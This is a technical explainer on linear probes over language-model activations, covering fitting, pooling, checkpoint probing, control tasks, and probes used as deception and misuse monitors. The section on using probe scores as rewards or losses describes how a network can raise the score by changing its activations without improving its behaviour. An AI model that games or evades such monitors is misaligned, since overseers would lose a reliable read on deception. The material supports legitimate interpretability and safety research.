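# Using linear probes on model activations to understand and improve training

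## What a probe is, how it is fitted and where it can enter training

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to a neural network's internal activations to test whether those activations predict some property. The property can be almost anything a person can label, such as a word's part of speech, the truth of a statement or the honesty of a chatbot's answer. Fitting the probe doesn't change the network. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the name and compared probes to thermometers.

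Probes take little extra compute, because a model already computes its activations to answer. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports that they use six orders of magnitude less compute than monitoring with a second language model. Google has deployed probes in Gemini to detect attempted misuse, drawing on work described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). In both cases, the probes monitor a model that has already been trained. Probes can also be used during training, and where in the process they are used matters a good deal.

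### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of several thousand numbers for each. That vector passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and 80 in the larger Llama-3.3-70B. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position separately. Both add their output to the vector they received. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step as

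h(layer ℓ) = h(layer ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

The vector after layer 20 is therefore the token's starting vector plus the contributions of forty modules. This running sum is the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position is an activation, written h below. What an early layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, which is partly why a single vector from the middle of the network is worth examining.

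### Fitting a probe

Fitting a probe starts with labelled examples that differ in the property and, ideally, in nothing else. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built a deception probe from 306 facts. Each fact appears twice, once after an instruction that the assistant is honest and once after an instruction that it is deceptive. Each is cut off five words early, so that the assistant could still finish it honestly or deceptively. They took activations only from the words of the fact, which are identical in both versions. If they had included the instruction, a probe could have scored perfectly by detecting the word "deceptive". McKenzie and colleagues had a similar problem when they asked GPT-4o to write high-stakes and low-stakes messages (high stakes meaning that the model's actions could have serious real-world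 consequences). Particular words revealed which messages in the first batch were high-stakes, so they rebuilt the dataset in stages and removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could sort.

Next, the researcher runs the model on the examples and stores the activations from one layer. Researchers usually choose the layer by fitting probes at many layers and keeping the one whose probe does best on parts of the training data held out in turn. Bajwa and Poesio chose layer 12 of 32 for deception, layer 19 for sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and layer 20 for high stakes.

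An example has an activation for each token, but the classifier must return one result for the whole example, so the tokens have to be pooled. Last-token pooling keeps only the final activation because, as *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) explains, the last token is the only position that has drawn on all the others. Mean pooling scores every token and averages the scores. Attention pooling learns a second vector q along with the probe and gives each token j, with activation hⱼ, the weight exp(q·hⱼ) divided by the sum of those terms over all tokens. A probe with attention pooling is no longer strictly linear, since the weights also depend on the activations.

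No pooling rule is best in every setting. Researchers mostly compare them by AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random example with the property higher than a random example without it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. McKenzie and colleagues found that attention pooling worked best for high-stakes messages, with the mean close behind and the last token consistently poor. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), an audit of activation probes and guard models, found nearly the reverse, with an AUROC of 0.952 for the last token and 0.853 for the mean over all tokens. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) tested 19 rules on 17 concepts in three models. The last token averaged 0.764 and the best rule 0.780, but the gap widened to between 0.042 and 0.113 on concepts of medium difficulty.

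Differences in the data probably explain most of this. Last-token probes did better on Bajwa and Poesio's sycophancy set, where the replies share a template and differ mainly in the final word. Whether a situation is high-stakes, however, can depend on the whole conversation. In long prompts, averaging over thousands of harmless tokens dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage, so Kramár and colleagues used the highest-scoring token instead.

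With one activation per example, the classifier itself is short:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The probe's weight vector w has one entry for each entry of h. The dot product w·h multiplies matching entries and sums the results, b shifts the total, and the sigmoid function σ maps it to a number p between 0 and 1. Logistic regression fits w and b by minimising the cross-entropy, which is −log p for an example that has the property and −log(1 − p) for one that lacks it. Every local minimum of this loss is also a global minimum. There are often more weights than examples, so researchers usually add a penalty on large weights.

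There is an even simpler way to get w, which needs no optimisation. Average the activations that have the property, average those that lack it, and subtract:

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, argued for this difference of means because logistic regression can miss the intended direction. Suppose that truth varies along one direction and an unrelated feature, such as topic, varies along another that is not at right angles to it. Logistic regression tilts w to cancel the interference from topic. This helps on data like the training data, but w no longer points along the truth direction. They also give a corrected version for new data that resemble the training data. It multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the within-class covariance, a matrix that describes how widely activations spread within each class.

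In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) built a continuous range of directions from the covariance-corrected one to the plain difference of means. They used each direction both to detect a concept and to steer, which means changing the model's behaviour by adding the direction to its activations. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, steering worked best either at the directions that detected best or further towards the plain difference of means. Bajwa and Poesio saw a similar split for deception and high stakes but a reversal for sycophancy, which they attributed partly to how the sycophancy data were built. It therefore makes sense to decide whether a direction is for detection or steering before choosing how to compute it.

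### A worked example in two dimensions

In a two-dimensional example with invented numbers, four deceptive answers produce the activations (3, 1), (4, 2), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and four honest answers produce (1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2). The deceptive mean is (3, 2) and the honest mean is (1, 1), so the difference of means is w = (2, 1), and an answer at (x, y) scores 2x + y. The point halfway between the two means scores 5.5. Using 5.5 as the threshold, which is the same as setting b = −5.5, puts all four deceptive answers above the threshold (7, 10, 6 and 9) and all four honest answers below it (2, 1, 5 and 4).

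That proves little, since the same eight answers fixed the direction. Take ten new ones. Five deceptive answers at (4, 3), (4, 1), (3, 2), (3, 0) and (2, 0) score 11, 9, 8, 6 and 4. Five honest answers at (2, 3), (1, 3), (1, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 0) score 7, 5, 3, 2 and 0. The classes now overlap, and the error rates depend on where the threshold goes:

| Threshold | True positive rate (deceptive answers flagged) | False positive rate (honest answers flagged) |
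|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 5 of 5 = 100% | 2 of 5 = 40% |
| 5.5 | 4 of 5 = 80% | 1 of 5 = 20% |
| 7.5 | 3 of 5 = 60% | 0 of 5 = 0% |

AUROC doesn't require a threshold. The deceptive answer scores higher in 22 of the 25 possible pairs of one deceptive and one honest answer, so the AUROC is 0.88. Applying the sigmoid doesn't change the order of the scores. It converts the score of the answer at (3, 0), which is 0.5 above the threshold, to 0.62. This looks like a probability, but nobody has checked that 62% of such answers are deceptive.

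Logistic regression with a very light penalty would have given a different direction. When the training classes separate perfectly, it approaches the direction that leaves the widest gap between them, which here is (1, 1), with the line at x + y = 3.5. On the ten new answers, that probe correctly flags three deceptive answers and wrongly flags two honest ones. These answers are invented, and it could easily do better on a different invented set.

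A probe with a high AUROC can still make many errors at the threshold where it is used. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. On the test data, with the threshold set to flag 1% of low-stakes cases, it caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%. If one conversation in a thousand is high-stakes, this probe would flag 43 high-stakes conversations and 999 low-stakes ones in every 100,000. It may still be useful as a filter that passes suspicious cases to a more expensive check, but using it as a source of labels or rewards would train the model on all those errors.

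The choice of test data matters as much as the threshold. Kramár and colleagues set the threshold on one set of prompts and tested the probe on prompts from different distributions. Three of Bajwa and Poesio's five deception probes had an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out facts in the training format, but none of the five got above 0.706 on role-play scenarios. A separate check is to refit the probe on random labels. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

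### Are concepts directions?

A linear probe can only detect a property that varies along a straight line in activation space. The linear representation hypothesis is the expectation that many properties do. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces it to early word vectors, in which "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if gender were a fixed step in one direction. The strong form of the hypothesis covers every feature a network uses, while the weak form covers only some.

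The strong form is false. Engels and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), found the days of the week arranged in a circle, which takes two dimensions, so no single line can represent them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, later showed that the circle behaves more like seven separate states than a continuous loop. Mentioning a time of day moved a weekday's activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. A linear probe with seven outputs can still tell the days apart, because each day lies furthest out in its own direction.

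The weak form has plenty of support and is hard to refute, and Lee and colleagues doubt that it should be called a hypothesis. Success with one feature in one model doesn't guarantee success with another, so they want each claim to be tied to a specific model, layer, feature and dataset. Their best example is a small network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The board state was linearly readable all along, but the first set of labels didn't match how the network represented it.

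"The direction of a concept" can mean either a probe's weight vector or a difference between activations. Both are lists of numbers of the same length, and papers often treat them as interchangeable. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that they respond oppositely to a change of scale. If we stretch the first axis of the worked example tenfold, the difference of means goes from (2, 1) to (20, 1), but the probe must go from (2, 1) to (0.2, 1) to give the same scores as before.

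A probe that works well shows only that the property can be decoded from the activations. As Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers*, the network may not use that property.

### The training methods

Training changes a network's weights, which changes its activations. A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it in the same way on a smaller set of chosen examples, raising the probability of the answers they contain.

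Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on fixed pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a reference copy of the model, usually the model as it was before DPO began.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule gives each a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

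Reinforcement learning often includes a KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty, which grows as the model's next-token probabilities move away from those of a reference model. The penalty limits changes in the activations only to the extent that they change these probabilities.

### Six routes into training

The mildest use of probes is diagnosis. Researchers fit them to a network during or after training and look at the scores, for instance to see at which layer a property becomes readable. Alain and Bengio kept the probes' errors from updating the network's weights, so the probes did not influence training. But a team that repeatedly discarded runs with bad scores would still slowly select for networks that score well.

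A probe can also help choose training data. It scores candidate examples, and the developer drops, reweights or rewrites the ones it flags. The network then trains on the resulting data with its usual loss. The probe is not part of that loss, so training does not reward the network for a lower probe score. The risk is that the probe misses examples it should have flagged, and the network still learns from them.

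When a probe is used to label data, its score decides which of two answers counts as preferred, and the pair is then used in DPO. The labels are fixed before training starts, so later changes in the network's activations can't alter them, and training doesn't directly reward the network for distorting the probe's reading. The network still learns to write the kind of answer the probe favours, including the kinds it favours by mistake. If the developer relabels with fresh activations after every round, each round of training begins to affect the labels used in the next.

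When the probe's score is used as a reward, training reinforces whatever scores well, whether the behaviour improved or only the activations changed. Either change can raise the score if the probe reads the activations of the network being trained. If it instead reads those of a frozen copy that processes the finished text, the score can change only when the text does. This leaves fewer ways to raise the score without improving the behaviour, but the network can still learn to produce text that scores well for the wrong reasons.

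The most direct way to train on a probe's score is to add it to the loss function. The gradient of the score, w·h + b, with respect to the activation h is w, so at every training step the gradient shows exactly how to change the activation to lower the score, without trial and error over different answers. The developer can keep the probe frozen during training or refit it repeatedly as the activations change.

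Editing activations uses the probe's direction but leaves its score out of the training signal. Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along w, replacing h with h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w, while steering adds a multiple of w. In fine-tuning, the developer applies the edit every time the network processes an example and trains on the ordinary loss. This loss does not reward a better probe score, but if the ablated information helped to predict the training answers, training can lower the loss by rebuilding that information in a form the edit does not remove. Steering towards a property during fine-tuning can instead reduce how much the network learns to produce that property, because the edit already supplies it.

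## Using probes to see what training does to a network

Alain and Bengio developed probes in 2016 to find out what each layer of an image classifier contributes. They started from information theory, which gives an unhelpful answer. Each layer computes its activation from the previous layer's activation and nothing else, so it can lose information about the image but can't add any. If X is the image, Y its label and A₁, A₂ and so on the activations at successive layers, then

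H(Y | X) ≤ H(Y | A₁) ≤ H(Y | A₂) ≤ …

where H(Y | A) is the entropy of the label given the activation, meaning how uncertain an ideal observer who sees A would still be about Y. By this measure, no layer is ever better than the raw image.

The measure ignores how hard the information is to use. For example, four points might fall into two classes, with (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in one and (1, −1) and (−1, 1) in the other. No straight line separates the classes. A layer that outputs |x + y| turns the points into 2, 2, 0 and 0, so a threshold at 1 separates them. The layer has destroyed information, because (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both become 2, but it has made the classes linearly separable. An image classifier ends in a linear layer, so its earlier layers have to make the classes linearly separable too. A linear probe at each layer measures how separable the classes are at that point in the network.

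### What the first probes found

In ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, the probes' error fell from 99% at the first position to 31% at the last. In Inception v3, another image classifier, probe error after two weeks of training also fell gradually from layer to layer, with almost no reversals. Some of Inception's layers hold more than 400,000 values, so Alain and Bengio fitted each probe to 1,000 values chosen at random, which makes the Inception numbers rougher and favours the smaller layers.

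Depth alone doesn't produce this pattern. In an untrained 32-layer network, given data that a linear classifier could sort perfectly at the input, the probe error rose with every layer until the last probes did little better than random guessing. But in a small untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, random weights cut the error from 8% to 2%. An untrained network can therefore make a property either harder or easier to read, so a probe score on a trained network means little without the same probe's score on an untrained copy.

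Their best example of probes as a debugging tool is a digit classifier with 128 layers, deliberately made far too deep. Networks of this type stopped training properly at around 64 layers. They added a skip connection that carried the input straight to layer 64, and the network then trained, with its loss falling as expected. But the probes showed that layers 1 to 63 passed on no useful signal, even after long training. A developer who watched only the loss would have concluded that training had worked and kept running a network in which half the layers did nothing.

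Another repair worked better. Alain and Bengio attached an extra classifier at every sixteenth layer and added its error to the training loss. Unlike probes, these classifiers do update the network. All parts of the 128-layer network now trained, and the probes showed each layer's error dropping shortly after that of the layer before it. Inception v3 has a similar auxiliary classifier on a side branch. Early in training, its error was slightly lower than the main output's, which fits the idea that it guides the layers beneath it. Alain and Bengio took this as support for auxiliary losses in very deep networks. They concluded that a developer who adds a skip connection should check what it does to the layers it bypasses, not that skip connections are bad.

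They had also hoped to track Inception's whole training run by fitting about 20 probes to each hourly copy of the network, but gave up because it took too much computation. Storing the activations before fitting any probes saved them time, because they could read 6,000 examples a second from disk but run only about 100 images a second through ResNet-50.

### Probing at successive checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of the network's weights saved partway through training. Fitting the same kind of probe to each checkpoint gives a learning curve for a property, with training steps on one axis and probe accuracy on the other. For the curve to mean anything, only the network may change. The researcher keeps the labelled examples, the split between training and test data, the pooling rule and the fitting settings fixed, and refits the probe's weights each time, because the direction that carries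 the property can move. (Whether an old probe still works on a retrained model is a separate question, for a later section.)

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, probed checkpoints of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They used the same positions from human games at every checkpoint. AlphaZero's own games changed as it improved, so a probe tested on those might have scored better simply because the positions had become easier to judge. They also fitted probes to the raw board, to see what the network's computation added, and to random numbers, a control related to the random-label control.

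One set of probes used AlphaZero's activations to predict the overall score that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, gives a position. Their r², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average, stayed low for the first 16,000 of a million training steps. It passed 0.75 in the middle layers by step 64,000 and levelled off around step 128,000. For many other concepts, r² began to rise at about step 32,000, when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was also changing fast. A second training run gave much the same curves.

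In the well-trained network, probes for threats and differences in material were most accurate at an early layer and much less accurate later on. McGrath and colleagues suggest that later layers either use this information and discard it or store it in a nonlinear form. Linear probes can't distinguish between these explanations. A trainer who probed only the last layer might have wrongly concluded that AlphaZero never learned to spot threats.

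*Probing Across Time* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) is the early reference point for language models. It retrained RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in masked words, and tested about 62 checkpoints over a million updates. Linear probes for linguistic properties, such as parts of speech, made 97% of their total improvement in the first fifth of training. The study tested facts, common sense and reasoning by scoring the model's own predictions instead of fitting probes. Most tests of facts and common sense took more than half of training to reach 97% of their total improvement, and many reasoning skills never developed.

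They also tried small neural networks as probes, and the learning curve nearly disappeared. These stronger probes scored far higher than the linear ones even on a RoBERTa with random weights, in some cases close to their best score at any checkpoint. A probe that can learn to compute the property itself can't show when the network learned to compute it. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), which studies whether models track who did what to whom, accounts for this problem in its definitions. It calls information "decodable" if a linear probe can extract it from the frozen model, and "emergent" only if the probe also beats one fitted to a random network of the same architecture.

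A trainer can use such curves to decide how long to train and what data to use. When Liu and colleagues increased the amount of Wikipedia text from 4 to 12 gigabytes, the final scores barely changed. A 36-gigabyte mixture of Wikipedia, news and stories improved every kind of knowledge they tested. They suggest that variety matters more than quantity. This is plausible, but the mixture was also three times the size of the larger Wikipedia set, and they had no single-source run of that size to compare it with.

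### Newer results from pretraining

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) applied the method to OLMo-2 1B, an open model with one billion weights and published checkpoints. The study used 37 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps up to step 36,000, which covers about 76 billion tokens, or the first 3 to 4% of pretraining. Each probe had to distinguish the two sentences in closely matched pairs. In the simplest moral set, a loaded word replaces a neutral one ("betrayed" for "greeted"). In the harder set, the changed word is mild and the moral meaning depends on the rest of the sentence, as when someone lies to "protect" or to "humiliate" a brother. The onset in the table is the first checkpoint at which accuracy, averaged over all 16 layers, reached 0.70.

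| What the probe distinguishes | Onset (step) | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Accuracy of a word-counting classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded words | 1,000 | 0.960 | 0.86 |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 2,000 | 0.976 | 0.80 |
| Moral meaning in context | 5,000 | 0.769 | 0.63 |
| Correct or broken syntax | 6,000 | 0.774 | 0.59 |

The onsets may mostly reflect how the datasets were built, rather than the order in which the model learned these things. The onset column runs in exactly the same order as the last column, so the easier a dataset is for a classifier that only counts words, the sooner the probe succeeds on it. Reblitz-Richardson accepts this and relies on a different test for moral meaning in context. The harder set contains four types of sentence that share almost none of the words that change. A probe fitted to three types and tested on the fourth scored 0.848 on the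 finished model, against 0.598 for word counting. Over the early checkpoints, the probe's score on this test rose from 0.55, close to guessing, to 0.78 by step 5,000 and about 0.82 by step 9,000. This test gives much better evidence than the onsets that the model had learned something beyond vocabulary, and a better estimate of when.

Another problem is that a probe's learning curve can go flat while the network is still changing. The probe for morally loaded words reached about 95% accuracy by step 4,000 and stayed there for the remaining 32,000 steps. Reblitz-Richardson therefore measured how much random noise the activations could take before the probe's accuracy dropped below 60%. This tolerance fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, but most of the apparent increase in fragility was an artefact of using noise of a fixed size. Such noise does more damage to small activations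 than to large ones, and activations are about eight times larger in the late layers than in the early ones. When the noise was scaled to the typical size of each layer's activations, tolerance changed little, going from 13.8 to 15.0.

Scaled noise tolerance differed in one case where probe accuracy did not. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned three copies of the step-1,000 checkpoint, one on fables and fairy tales, one on repetitive statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on Darwin's prose. All three ended with a probe accuracy of 0.74 or 0.75, too close to help someone choose between the datasets. The copy trained on repetitive statements had a scaled tolerance of 1.37, compared with 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between it and the fables copy ran from 0.01 to 0.91, which barely excludes zero, so the evidence for a difference is weak.

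A learning curve may rise more because of how often the model has seen the relevant facts than because of how long it has trained. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) tested OLMo models at checkpoints between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens. For each of a set of factual relations, it checked whether a linear map could take the model's activation for a subject, such as a country, to the matching object, such as its capital. Whether a good map existed correlated strongly with how often the relation's subjects and objects had appeared together in the training data. Once their average count passed a threshold, a good map was very likely, even early in pretraining. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that if a kind of fact isn't linearly readable yet, adding text that mentions it may help more than training for longer.

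### Did the training method do what it was meant to do?

Learning curves show what a network learned. A trainer may also want to know whether the network learned something specific they meant to teach it, such as people's preferences.

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, tried to measure this for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings supply the reward. They rewarded three small language models for writing positive film reviews, using a dictionary in which people had rated words from −4 to +4. Next they wrote sentences in threes, such as a film being "great", "okay" or "awful". The distance between a model's activations for "great" and "okay" served as the strength of its implicit positive feedback. The distance between "awful" and "okay", with a minus sign, served as its negative feedback.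 They fitted a linear regression to predict these values from the activations and compared its predictions with the human ratings. (The regression read a sparse version of the activations from the five MLP modules that had changed most in training.)

The agreement was weak, as measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of words and 0 if they are unrelated. The best model, Pythia-160m, scored 0.093, which corresponds to ordering about 55% of word pairs correctly. The other two scored 0.042 and 0.023, too low to distinguish from chance. The probes were much better at telling positive words from negative ones, predicting the right sign for 76 to 82% of positive words and 84 to 92% of negative ones. On models trained with DPO to be either helpful and harmless or deliberately toxic, probes that predicted only "positive" or "negative" were at least 99.8% accurate.

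That last number doesn't prove that the models absorbed their feedback. The plus and minus signs came from how Marks and colleagues built the sentences, so a probe can learn them from any model that represents the difference between praise and insult. Language models probably represent it before anyone gives them feedback. The baseline for the word ratings was a regression with random weights, which doesn't rule out this explanation. Fitting the same probe to each model before its feedback training would be a fairer comparison. There is some evidence that the models did absorb the feedback, because the probe's errors were larger for words that the trained model rarely wrote, as one would expect if it had learned less about them. The method also produces a list of suspicious cases for a trainer to check, such as "precious", which people rated at 2.7 and the probe on one model put at −0.81.

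Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, examined an auxiliary loss in a model that answers questions about images. Before answering, the model produces a few "latent" vectors that aren't words and feeds each one back in as its next input. The hope is that these vectors hold the relevant part of the picture. To encourage this, developers add a term to the loss:

loss = answer loss + 0.1 × (mean squared difference between h and v)

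Here h is the activation at a latent position and v is a vector that encodes the right region of the image. Developers have often judged the result by the cosine similarity of h and v, which measures how closely they point in the same direction, assuming that better alignment means better answers. Zhang and colleagues trained five variants of one three-billion-weight model and tested them on 191 multiple-choice questions. They fitted one probe for the correct answer at the position where the model starts its answer, and another to the latent vector it feeds back.

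| Variant | Cosine similarity | Accuracy (%) | Probe at the answer (%) | Probe at the latent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.555 | 70.2 | 69.1 | 32.5 |
| Noise added to inputs in training | 0.556 | 71.7 | 66.0 | 41.9 |
| Auxiliary loss dropped partway | 0.464 | 69.6 | 64.9 | 33.0 |
| Latents trained in two stages | 0.777 | 57.1 | 50.2 | 35.6 |
| Latents trained in three stages | 0.769 | 57.1 | 48.7 | 34.6 |

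The two variants with the best alignment gave the worst answers. Probes could read the answer from the activations just before the model wrote it, but could barely read it from the latents, which may explain why better alignment didn't help. Always choosing the most common of the four answer letters would score 37%, and four of the five latent probes did worse than that. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the latents with zeros, noise or latents from another question. No replacement changed accuracy by more than 4.2 percentage points, or eight questions, and the three-stage variant improved under every replacement.

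They conclude that the auxiliary loss acts on the model through the weights that all positions share, and hardly at all through the latents it was supposed to improve. The evidence that the latents carry little of the answer is good, because probing the latents and replacing them led to the same conclusion. The correlation of −0.94 between alignment and accuracy is less reliable, because it comes from five models and depends on the two staged variants. Among the other three, the one with the worst alignment also had the lowest accuracy. Every variant trained with the auxiliary loss for at least part of the run, so the comparison can't show how much the loss helped. The practical lesson for a trainer is to probe the representation that an auxiliary loss targets, then damage it and check whether the model's behaviour changes, before trusting a metric that the loss itself optimises.

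### Linear evaluation and fitting the head first

Self-supervised learning methods train a network on unlabelled data, for instance by teaching it to give similar activations to two crops of the same photograph. Their losses measure different things, so comparing the losses wouldn't show which method learned more useful features. Researchers therefore often use a probe's accuracy as the main score, an approach called linear evaluation. They freeze each network, fit a linear classifier to its last-layer activations on the same labelled dataset, and rank the methods by test accuracy. Since every network gets the same kind of weak classifier, differences in accuracy should come from the features.

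The ranking applies most directly to people who will keep the network frozen. Many will fine-tune it instead, and a method that stores useful information in a nonlinear form could score badly in linear evaluation but well after fine-tuning. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* uses the gap in scores between a fully fine-tuned model and a frozen one with a linear probe to estimate how much a model still had to learn after pretraining.

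Fine-tuning can improve the features as well as the classifier, but it doesn't always beat a linear classifier trained on frozen features. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) found in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that the better method depends on the test data. Across ten image datasets, fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy on data like the training data, against 83% for the linear classifier. On data from a different source, such as sketches instead of photographs, fine-tuning averaged 59%, against 66% for the linear classifier.

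They trace the loss to the "head", the new linear layer that turns features into answers. It usually starts with random or zero weights, so its early errors are large, and correcting them also changes the features underneath it. But the features change only for the kinds of input that appear in the training data. Suppose, as an invented example, that a pretrained network turns an input (x₁, x₂) into the feature x₁ + x₂, and the correct answer is twice that feature. The only training example is (1, 0), with the answer 2. If the pretrained network stays frozen, the head learns the weight 2 and also gets the unseen input (0, 1) right.

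Now we fine-tune all the weights, starting the head at 0. Gradient descent in very small steps raises the head's weight and the network's weight on x₁ together until their product is 2. At that point the head's weight is about 1.25 and the weight on x₁ is about 1.6. The weight on x₂ doesn't change, because x₂ was 0 in the only training example. The model fits that example perfectly, but its answer for (0, 1) is about 1.25 instead of 2.

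If the developer fits the head first, it already has the weight 2 when fine-tuning begins. The training error is then zero, so no gradient distorts the features. With real data the error won't be zero, but it will be much smaller than with a random head. Kumar and colleagues tested this two-step method on the same ten datasets. It beat ordinary fine-tuning by one percentage point on familiar data and by ten on unfamiliar data, and it changed the features 10 to 100 times less. Fitting the linear head first takes little extra compute.

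Fitting the head first protects the pretrained features, so it helps most when those features are good and the new data differ a lot from the training data. With features from an older and weaker self-supervised method, ordinary fine-tuning could beat the frozen network even on unfamiliar data. Fine-tuning also beat the frozen network when the new test images closely resembled the training images, although fitting the head first still gave the best result there.

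## When a high probe score is evidence about the model

A probe can score well for three reasons. The network may represent the property. The probe may have learned to compute the property from other information in the activations, such as which word the network is processing. Or the probe may detect something simpler that correlates with the property in the data. A deception probe, for example, could have the same accuracy on held-out examples whether it detects deception, relies on words memorized from its deceptive training examples, or detects an instruction to lie in the prompt.

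If the probe responds only to the instruction, using it to filter training data removes prompts that contain the instruction and leaves in any deceptive answers given without it.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They used ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers on top of a fixed vector for each word, and probed it for parts of speech, using 45 tags such as "singular noun". They then built a control task, which is a copy of the real task with random labels:

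1. Draw a random tag for every distinct word in the vocabulary, keeping each tag about as common as it is in real text.
2. Give every occurrence of a word the same tag, whatever the sentence. "Run" is a verb in "they run" and a noun in "a long run", but in the control task it might be an adverb in both.
3. Fit the same kind of probe, with the same settings, to the same activations and the random tags.
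4. Subtract the accuracy on the random tags from the accuracy on the real ones. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

No network could have learned the random tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and remembering its tag.

Suppose a test text has 100 words, all of which appear in the probe's training data, and 92 of them have their usual tag. A probe that works as a lookup table, with one stored tag per word, gets 92 right on the real task and 100 on the control task, so its selectivity is −8 points. A probe that reads parts of speech well but can't identify words might get 95 right on the real task and 10 on the control task, where it always guesses the most common tag. Its selectivity is 85 points. The two probes have similar accuracy on the real task, but the lookup table's score is no evidence that the network represents parts of speech.

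Hewitt and Liang's probes on ELMo's first layer fell between these extremes:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

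Adding a hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones, so the small gain on the real task may come from the probe's extra capacity. The probes' errors also suggest this. The probe with a hidden layer often labelled names such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural, and Hewitt and Liang suspect that it had combined separate signs of a plural and of a proper name. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Even so, a linear probe can also fit random tags. This one had about 46,000 weights and got 71% of them right. Shrinking the probes helped with almost no loss of accuracy, while dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably help.

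Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. A linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer, 96.6% on its second, and 96.3% on an untrained network that received the same word vectors. The second layer's score was only 0.3 points above the untrained network's, but the probe was much less accurate on the random tags when it used the second layer. It scored 65.2% there, compared with 71.2% on the first layer and 75.7% on the untrained network. Words are harder to identify from the second layer, so word lookup explains less of the probe's high score on that layer.

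### What control accuracy depends on

Control tasks seem to measure only what the probe itself learns, because the activations can't contain random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) checked this by repeating the part-of-speech experiment on GPT-2 and on a copy with its weights randomly reset. It also tried a method with no separate probe, which learns a series of vectors to place before the input so that GPT-2 itself outputs the tag.

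| Method | Trained: real tags (%) | Trained: random tags (%) | Untrained: real tags (%) | Untrained: random tags (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Learned prompt | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

Accuracy on the random tags fell for every method when the network was untrained. That accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, since a probe can only look up a word's tag if it can tell which word it has. The two checks also lead to opposite conclusions about the learned prompt. It has the lowest selectivity on the trained network, at 19.8 points, but on the untrained network it barely beats always guessing the most common tag, which scores 12.6%. Li and colleagues conclude that the prompt learns the least by itself. That may be too generous, because a prompt has to work through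 the network and, as they acknowledge, random weights may garble it.

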